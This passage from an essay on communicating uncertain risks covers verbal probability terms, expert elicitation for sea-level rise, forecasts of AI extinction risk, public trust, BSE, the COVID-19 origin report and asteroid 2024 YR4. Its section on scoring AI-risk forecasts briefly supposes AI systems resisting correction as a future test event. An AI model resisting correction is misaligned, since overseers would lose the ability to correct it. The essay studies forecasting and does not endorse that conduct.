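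Jurors noticed the caution in "cannot exclude" but still treated the statement as substantial evidence of guilt. Taken literally, it means almost the same as "inconclusive", since an inconclusive test does not exclude the gun either. An examiner might say "cannot exclude" because some of the marks agree, which would be real evidence that a reasonable juror might give some weight. But jurors had little basis for judging how much weight it deserved, and they could not learn from the phrase alone how many other guns would also pass the test.

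The second experiment gave 1,260 people one of three conclusions, and some of them also read a cross-examination of the expert. People given "cannot exclude" again returned significantly more guilty verdicts than those given "inconclusive", and the cross-examination did not consistently lead jurors to discount the evidence. "Consistent with" has a similar meaning to "cannot exclude". Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) report in *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony* that restricting examiners to that phrase did not work.

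*Patients' Interpretations of Radiology Reports* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2016) describes a survey of 115 people waiting for scans at a university hospital in St Louis. They rated how likely cancer was given each of ten phrases from radiology reports, on a scale where 1 meant 0–25%, 2 meant 26–50%, and so on up to 5 for 100%. "Cannot exclude" had the lowest average, 2.23, but that is still slightly above the score for 26–50%. Radiologists often use the phrase merely because they lack enough information to dismiss a diagnosis.

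The patients rated "probably represents cancer" at 4.16 and "represents cancer" at only 3.51, although "represents cancer" is the stronger claim. Either many of them misunderstood the task or they take a plain statement less seriously than one with "probably" in it. In both cases, the survey is better evidence that patients struggle with such phrases than of the exact probability they attach to each one.

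In court and in hospital, people who misread "cannot exclude" are most likely to take it as an endorsement. This is a reasonable mistake, because people expect experts to mention only what is relevant. A juror who hears that a gun cannot be excluded assumes that the examiner had a reason to bring it up. Readers of a food safety panel's report are likely to reason in the same way.

The sentence-completion test suggests the same conclusion. "It cannot be ruled out that the area will be flooded, because" goes naturally with "it is close to the river", so the phrase resembles "a small possibility" more than "unlikely". If so, the results for "a small possibility" should also apply to it, and readers would attend to the harm instead of dismissing it. But Juanchich and colleagues did not test the phrase, and they cite earlier research in which wording with a negation led to more varied interpretations.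 "Cannot be ruled out" contains two negations, so readers may interpret it less consistently.

"Cannot be ruled out" may also suggest a dispute, for the opposite reason to "unlikely". People normally say that something cannot be ruled out when somebody else has tried to rule it out. A reader could therefore picture a cautious panel correcting overconfident colleagues, even if all the scientists agree that the evidence is inconclusive. This prediction comes from research on conversation and has no experiment behind it. The related phrases "not impossible" and "no evidence" are even less well covered. Duan and colleagues' table includes neither, although expert bodies often use "no evidence".

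### Words, numbers or both

The IPCC prints its definitions, but most news readers never see them. David Budescu of Fordham University and his colleagues tested whether seeing them matters in a study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, published in 2014. Participants read IPCC sentences and said what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant. Only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC did, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, and the figure rose to 40% when the numerical meanings appeared beside the words.

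Study participants interpreted terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher, so both were read as closer to 50%. The IPCC defines "very likely" as more than 90%, but Fordham University reported that most participants took it to mean about 70%. Printing the numbers beside the terms helped most with the extreme terms, doubling the share of correct interpretations. The pattern was similar across 17 languages, so the problem is not limited to English.

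Even when given the numbers, 60% of readers interpreted the terms differently from the IPCC. One of the researchers said that people let their opinions influence how they interpret what they read. That fits the results on warming in the UK, where people's prior expectations affected how they judged the forecast.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people intelligence-style statements in four formats. Understanding improved substantially only when the numerical range appeared in brackets directly after the probability phrase. Definitions that readers had to look up or click on helped little. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and the two together on 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, did better than words alone and made it easier for people to tell high probabilities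 from low ones.

Another approach is to fit the definitions to the readers. Emily Ho, Budescu and two colleagues surveyed people in Britain and Australia about what they already meant by each term and built a scale from the answers. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Understanding Uncertainty*, this made interpretations 63% more consistent in Britain and 100% more consistent in Australia. This approach would require expert bodies to agree on one scale. Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2023) reports that "likely" currently means 66–90% at EFSA, 66–100% at the IPCC and 60–90% at NATO.

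Adding a percentage to "unlikely" does not remove everything the word suggests. *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?* describes an experiment in which people chose the values in a range that fitted the word, the number or the two together. People still tended to choose values at the high end when "20% chance" followed "unlikely". A panel that uses both will improve readers' estimates of the probability, but some readers may still picture an outcome too extreme to happen.

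In EFSA's guidance, Hart and colleagues go further and advise communicators not to turn numerical probabilities into words at all. They also advise reporting the more likely outcome to a general audience, so that a 5% chance of harm becomes 95% certainty of no harm. There is a good reason for this, because "5% certain of harm" sounds like support for the view that harm will occur. But in the fifth climate experiment, the equivalent wording without numbers, that an event was "likely" not to happen, drew attention away from the event. Writing "a 5% chance of harm" avoids both problems.

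### The wording that the evidence favours

For a harm with a probability of roughly 10% to 33%, the evidence favours naming the harm and describing its probability with an affirmative phrase and a number, as in "there is a small probability (10–33%) that warming will reach 3°C". Readers then pay attention to the event without thinking it more likely than the experts do. Juanchich and colleagues would keep "unlikely" for unsupported claims that people can safely ignore, such as the claim that present climate change is natural.

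This recommendation depends heavily on a single set of experiments. The six in the main article used only UK residents recruited online, who read a sentence or two about the climate and mostly finished in five minutes or less. None tested government officials, who read longer documents and can ask the writers questions. Budescu's results show that people in many countries interpret probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, but not that "unlikely" suggests dispute in Japanese or Portuguese. Juanchich and colleagues themselves want tests on climate scientists and policymakers.

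Wording that makes readers perceive more agreement among scientists is better only when the scientists do agree, as they generally do about the main IPCC findings. The IPCC reported low agreement about collapsing ice cliffs, so wording that suggested a consensus there would mislead readers. The panel should state that disagreement outright so that readers do not have to infer it from an adjective.

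The experiments are least useful for very small probabilities and for outcomes that have no estimate. "A small possibility" suggests 15% to 20%, so a panel that uses it for a one in a million risk will frighten people needlessly. The panel has to give the number instead, although none of these experiments tested how well readers understand figures that small. If the panel has no number, it cannot use the format that worked best. The results from jurors and patients are a reason not to use "cannot be excluded" alone, because many people will treat it as evidence that the harm is real. Adding why the experts mention the harm, and how little they know about its likelihood, might correct that impression, but the results for cross-examined firearms experts suggest that later explanations may not.

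## Whether experts can estimate the probability of something that has never happened

A panel can follow the advice to print a percentage only if it has one. Some scientists think that careful questioning of specialists will nearly always produce a usable figure, even for an event that has never happened. Others think such a figure is a guess, and that printing it makes it look more reliable than it is.

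### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, those she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. If she gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, she may have been wrong or merely unlucky, and only a long run of forecasts will show which. Nobody can collect a long run of global catastrophes, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

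An expert's record on other subjects gives limited help in judging her estimates of very small probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster will score better on the logarithmic rule, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it takes about a trillion. The Good Judgment Project, a tournament for human forecasters, settled only about 500 questions over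 four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*.

The example overstates the difficulty. Only one event in a hundred falls below the second forecaster's floor, and those events have an average chance of 0.5%, so he is seldom wrong and usually not by much. Suppose testers instead asked him about 300 unrelated events that each had a one in a million chance. He would say 1% every time, and almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions can therefore expose someone who says 1% when he should say one in a million. But the questions would have to be about ordinary rare events, such as bank failures, and a forecaster who is good at those may be very poor at forecasting ice sheets.

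Researchers check experts' probability estimates for unprecedented events indirectly. They score the same experts' short-range forecasts, see whether experts agree with one another, and reword questions to find out whether the answers change.

### Scoring the ice experts

Structured expert judgement tests specialists before using their answers. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied it to Greenland and Antarctica. The study brought together 22 ice specialists in early 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. Each specialist discussed the questions with the group and then answered privately, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity.

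Sixteen of the questions tested the experts on their own field, and the organisers could establish the answers. A well-calibrated expert's 5–95% ranges should contain about 14 of the 16 true answers. An expert whose ranges contain only eight has been far too confident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 16,000 attempts.

Bamber and colleagues weighted each specialist by the product of two scores, one for accuracy and one for informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges. Accuracy mostly determined the weights, because accuracy scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and informativeness scores by only a factor of three. Anyone whose accuracy fell below a cutoff got no weight. Eight of the 22 specialists met the cutoff, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. A stricter cutoff, chosen to give the best combined score, would have left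 two.

So most of these specialists, all active researchers, could not say accurately how uncertain they were. Bamber and colleagues regard six of the 13 passing as a high number for this kind of exercise. An ordinary survey would have given all 13 equal weight.

The eight specialists' combined judgement was that, with 5°C of warming, melting ice sheets would add 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the loss of mountain glaciers, Bamber and colleagues got these totals:

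| Warming by 2100 | Median rise | 83rd percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.69 m | 0.98 m | 1.26 m | 1.63 m |
| 5°C | 1.11 m | 1.74 m | 2.38 m | 3.29 m |

The city considering a sea wall needed to know whether a 2 m rise had more than a 5% chance. By these figures, the chance by 2100 is between 5% and 17% with 5°C of warming, and below 1% with 2°C. The city would still have to judge how much the world will warm, but these estimates are much more useful to it than being told only that a 2 m rise "cannot be ruled out".

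The 99th percentiles in the right-hand column are the weakest figures. The specialists gave nothing beyond the 95th percentile, so the 99th depends partly on the shape analysts chose for the curve above that point. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* turned one set of expert assessments of Antarctica into three different kinds of curve, and the projections differed considerably, particularly in the tails. Sixteen test questions are too few to check the 99th percentiles, because even a perfect forecaster would expect the true answer to exceed her 99th percentile only once in a hundred questions.

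Analysts also have to judge how likely extreme outcomes are to occur together. If the three ice sheets were independent, the chance of all three exceeding their 95th percentiles would be 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. If they always exceeded them together, it would be 1 in 20. Bamber and colleagues also asked the specialists how the ice sheets were linked, and accounting for those links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses the same exercise to show that ignoring such links can lead analysts to underestimate extremes.

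Critics doubt that answering test questions prepares experts to judge events that have never happened. An ice specialist, for example, may know how uncertain recent measurements are but have no sense of how likely ice cliffs are to collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that calibration against known data is hard to achieve for "never-before-observed phenomena driven by poorly understood processes". It also notes that experts have often been overconfident, even about physical constants such as the speed of light.

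The specialists' ranges were also wider in 2018 than in a similar exercise that Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall ran in 2012, although they knew more about ice by then. The IPCC and the US government have since treated the result cautiously. In 2021 the IPCC used expert judgement only for its low-confidence dashed curve, and the US government's highest scenario for 2100 is now 2 m, below the specialists' 95th percentile for 5°C.

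### Extinction by AI

Forecasts of human extinction caused by artificial intelligence have no equivalent of the ice specialists' test questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the largest attempt to get good forecasts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two.

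The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them saying 0.25% or less and another quarter saying 12% or more.

The participants had four months to argue and could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side substantially persuaded the other. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no result would arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

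The gap between the groups may also partly reflect who took part. Readers who commented on the 2023 announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out.

The organisers then tried a smaller group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Many of the disagreements came from broad views of how the world works that had little to do with AI.

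These figures are now old, and newer surveys have asked different questions. In 2023 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The audience at the Harvard event the paper studied averaged 50.5% on a similar question before the talks began, which suggests that such events attract people who are already worried about AI.

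The latest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI will cause more than 10% of the people then alive to die within a five-year period, a less severe outcome than extinction. The median estimate of the chance by 2100 was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Neither figure can be compared with the tournament's 3% to show whether experts have become more or less worried.

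Individual researchers have given higher numbers in public. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, said the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Reporters may quote these estimates side by side, but they aren't directly comparable because they differ in time period and conditions.

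### What the indirect checks have found

By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

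Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. The four measures all reflect the same general progress, so these errors are closer to one surprise than to four. Still, the 2026 panel thought that rapid progress made a catastrophe about five times as likely. If the superforecasters' low figures for extinction depended on expecting slow progress, those figures should rise.

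Participants' accuracy on short-range questions did not help show whose long-range forecasts to believe. Accuracy had close to zero correlation with their views on each long-run risk, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

Rewording the question greatly changed the public's answers. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction by AI before 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Examples with such small odds must have pulled the answers down, but percentages may equally pull them up, because people are used to percentages between 1 and 99. One of the Institute's staff thought the specialists were less open to this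 effect because most already had settled views, but the announcement included no test of this.

Organisers can also misread answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the first report from the panel it surveyed again in 2026, needed a correction after a critic pointed out that the Institute had presented answers as probabilities when the question asked for predictions of other forecasters' views.

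### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They accept that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by calculating from a reliable theory. Astronomers do both for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would wreck agriculture. For AI there are no similar events to count, and no theory relates a machine's abilities to the loss of human control over it, so forecasters have only intuition. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons given by participants in a forecasting tournament, they found speculation that anybody might offer, such as AI cooling the planet because computers run faster when cold.

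They also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for dismissing an event that happens than for exaggerating the chance of one that does not, so an unsure forecaster does best to report a figure from the upper part of her range.

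That last point is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under the scoring rule, her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for anyone who has to act. Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises a very small estimate for the same reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a forecaster's feeling that the probability is 10% is a poor one. Officials also don't always know how to interpret such estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

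Molly Hickman, a co-author of the tournament paper who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can track who turns out to be right, and that they can be used alongside scenarios. A more basic reply, which also applied to the sea wall, is that officials who get no number will act on their own guess. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves oppose restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. As one of their readers objected, this claim is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can estimate the risk.

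They answer in a footnote that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to supply the evidence. This is a reasonable rule about the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that an official's private guess is better than a panel's published range.

The range may still be useful. In the smaller study, the two sides' estimates were 0.12% and 20%. A precaution that would prevent the catastrophe is worth taking by both estimates if it costs less than 0.12% of the loss, and by neither if it costs more than 20%. The disagreement matters only for precautions that cost between those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach when they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

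### Forecasts that somebody can score

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones because people can score them. The 2026 panel made several, and its median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance by 2031. The panel also forecasts the length of task AI systems will be able to complete, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

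It is hard to write a forecasting question that can be scored. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

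A larger difficulty is that the two sides often expect the same things in the short run. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about the harm event in the 2026 survey, at 70%. Scoring forecasts that both sides share cannot show which side is right about extinction.

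A question helps test whether specialists or superforecasters are right only if their forecasts differ. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. Even a yes would mainly show which group had better foreseen the speed of AI progress. To learn who is right about the danger, the organisers need events that worried forecasters expect and sceptics do not, such as AI systems resisting correction in specified ways by a specified year, and both sides have to agree on these events in advance.

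## What reassurance and candour have done to public trust

Even a panel with a good estimate may hesitate to publish it, because officials often fear that admitting a possible disaster will frighten people or make the experts look incompetent. Psychologists have tested the second fear many times, mostly with everyday statistics. The evidence for higher stakes comes from history, including Britain's handling of "mad cow disease", the search for the origin of COVID-19, and an asteroid that briefly seemed to be heading for the Earth.

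### Ranges and vague admissions

The best-known experiments are by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of unemployed people at 1,484,000. One group read only that figure. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the figure with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

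Participants then rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop with the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the report was the same with or without the range, but fell from 4.55 to 4.19 with the vague sentence.

The pooled results of all four experiments, in standard deviations, follow the same pattern:

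| Effect on readers | Adding a range | Adding a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The team also tested a live article on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not lower trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7, so the result is weak evidence about people who distrust official figures. The fourth online experiment is more useful on that point because it concerned migration. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less, but caveats affected them no differently from anyone else.

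Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. In a second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, trust in the number followed the same pattern whether the figure described current deaths or a forecast, and no caveat affected trust in the source.

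Ranges may do so little damage to trust partly because readers overlook them. In the British study, a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 seemed no more uncertain to readers than the forecast alone. Van der Bles and colleagues had also found that doubling the width of a range did not make a number seem less certain. So a panel can print a range without losing trust, but it cannot assume that readers have noticed the uncertainty.

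Other research has mostly found the same. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found none. But in 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that Americans who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number. Opposite effects may also cancel out in the average, because some people think a source that admits doubt is more honest and others think it less competent, as *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* explains.

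The kind of uncertainty also affects credibility. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting disagreement among experts lowered it by 0.12. An earlier review of 48 experiments, *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, also traced most of the negative findings to disagreement. Both effects are small, but they give panels a reason to say plainly when their members agree that the evidence is inconclusive.

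"Cannot be ruled out" is closer to the vague sentence than to the range, so these experiments give little support to a panel that uses it alone. They also measured trust within minutes, before participants could learn whether the experts were right. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 participants read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link to heart inflammation, and then read that the finding had changed. Trust held up better among those the authority had told about the uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment by Batteux and colleagues, in which a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said. Trust fell overall, but less among people who had first heard a message that expressed uncertainty.

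### BSE: a warning that fell out of the message

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later the government asked a working party led by Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, what the disease meant for people. The group relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than 200 years without any known harm to people who ate them.

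In February 1989 Southwood's group reported that the risk to people appeared remote and that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". In the next sentence the group warned that if this assessment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It had acknowledged that its reasoning could be wrong, but it described only the consequences and not how likely that was. Ministers could quote the reassurance as a scientific finding but had no obvious use for the warning.

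In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle offal from human food as a precaution, which Southwood's group had recommended only for baby food. But officials played down the ban's importance for health. In May 1990, after a pet cat died of a similar brain disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. The chief medical officer said everyone could safely eat beef. As late as December 1995, the prime minister, John Major, said there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to humans. That was roughly true, but it offered little reassurance, because a disease that incubates for years would have left little evidence by then.

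On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. By October 2000, 77 people had died, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. The British total has since reached 178.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. It also found that the government was preoccupied with preventing "an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and concluded that the public felt betrayed in 1996. It found, too, that later officials had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as though it were scientifically certain.

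The inquiry's most useful finding was that officials had not explained the possible risk to humans to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. Workers who think a rule is there to calm the public have less reason to follow it carefully. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed for human food.

Phillips also criticised the scientists. The inquiry wrote that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" out of fear of causing alarm, and The Independent reported the inquiry's finding that this had happened repeatedly. The inquiry recommended precautions against a new disease even before anyone can prove that it harms people, because "uncertainty can justify action".

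### The origin of COVID-19: a verdict without an investigation

In January and February 2021 an international team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in China, working with an equal number of Chinese experts on where the virus that causes COVID-19 had come from. The joint report, published in March, ranked four explanations on a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely":

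| Explanation | Rating |
|---|---|
| The virus passed from its original host to people through another animal | Likely to very likely |
| It passed directly from its original host to people | Possible to likely |
| It arrived on frozen food | Possible |
| It escaped in a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

The case against a laboratory incident had three main parts. No laboratory had a record of a closely related virus before December 2019. The Wuhan laboratories that worked on coronaviruses were well managed. Their staff had reported no matching illness, and blood tests had found no past infections among them.

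All of this came from the laboratories themselves or the Chinese authorities. The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours and did not audit its records or test its staff. An innocent laboratory would have given the same answers as one that had not noticed an infection, or one that was hiding it. Suppose somebody thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of a laboratory origin, and that a laboratory with a leak had an even chance of giving a clean report anyway. The clean report should then lower that person's estimate to

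(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 11%

These figures are invented, but they show that unaudited denials can do little to support a phrase like "extremely unlikely". The scale didn't define its terms numerically, so a reader who knew the IPCC's scale would have taken the phrase to mean a chance of at most 5%.

The category was also narrower than it looked. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later told Danish television that a researcher infected while collecting samples from bats would count as direct infection from an animal, which the team had rated possible to likely. Many people would call that a laboratory accident. He also said that the Chinese side at first resisted any mention of a laboratory, then accepted one on condition that the report recommended no specific studies of it. Readers can learn less about the evidence from a rating negotiated this way than from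 one made by independent experts.

On the day the report was published, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that its assessment of a laboratory incident had not been extensive enough and that "all hypotheses remain on the table". In May, 18 scientists, including Marc Lipsitch, wrote in *Science* that the report had devoted four of its 313 pages to the possibility of a laboratory accident. In July, Tedros said that there had been a "premature push" to dismiss that possibility.

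WHO then appointed a permanent advisory group, which reported in June 2025. It found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory leak, because China had not provided the information the group needed. WHO had asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety in the city's laboratories. The group's members did not all agree. One resigned and three withdrew their names shortly before publication.

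The 2025 wording still amounts to "cannot be ruled out", but readers also learn which way the evidence leans, why one explanation remains open and what missing information might rule it out. The 2021 team could have written the same thing, since it lacked much of the same information. The change in wording therefore does not mean that a leak had become more likely, although people who had suspected one were bound to take it that way.

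Nobody can say how much trust WHO lost because of the first verdict, since by 2021 the subject was already part of the quarrel between the United States and China. The damage to the investigation was clearer. The report proposed follow-up studies for the explanations it favoured but almost nothing specific on laboratories, which made it easier to refuse access later.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4: publishing a number that goes up

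Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts its diameter at about 61 metres, large enough to devastate a city. The chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, under a protocol more than a decade old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Because astronomers had already agreed on the 1% trigger, nobody had to decide that week whether the public could cope with the news.

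NASA's estimate of the chance of impact rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever for an asteroid of this size or larger. Within a week it had fallen below 0.01%.

The rise did not mean that anything had gone wrong. Early observations leave a long, thin region of space where the asteroid might be on the day, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that region which the Earth takes up. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the region is 1.2 million kilometres long and every point on it is equally likely, the chance is

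12,700 / 1,200,000 ≈ 1%

New observations shorten the region. If it shrinks to 400,000 kilometres and still contains the Earth, the chance of impact rises to about 3%. If it no longer contains the Earth, the chance drops to nearly zero. The real calculation gives more weight to the middle of the region but works the same way.

Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, and new observations cut the region it could pass through to a third of its length. About one time in three, the Earth is still inside the region and the chance rises to 3%. Otherwise it falls to almost zero, so the average is still 1%. But the public sees only one sequence of estimates for each asteroid, and for most asteroids that attract attention, the estimates rise steadily and then collapse. This looks like a false alarm followed by a retreat, even though every figure was right when astronomers published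 it.

While an asteroid's estimated probability of hitting Earth was still rising, NASA and the European Space Agency told reporters that it might well rise further and would then most likely fall to zero, as it had for other asteroids. People who had read this could take the rise as expected, whereas those who had believed the assurances that British beef was safe had no reason to expect the later news that it might not be.

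The press called the asteroid a "city killer", and the phrase was still in use long after the danger to the Earth had passed. NASA's documentary *Planetary Defenders* (2026) opens with a series of such announcements, including one that there was now "a chance of a city-destroying asteroid". Yet no panic followed, and the agencies did not have to withdraw anything.

The estimate for the Moon followed the same course more slowly. Parolari (2026) reports in *Un asteroide de 60 metros volverá a acercarse en 2032* that the chance of a lunar impact in 2032 rose to 4.3% after the Earth was found to be safe. According to Farnocchia, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 then ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years. The correction did not spread well. In September 2026, seven months after astronomers had ruled out a lunar impact, a bdnews24.com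 headline still presented it as possible: *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon*.

### Reassurances that nobody remembers

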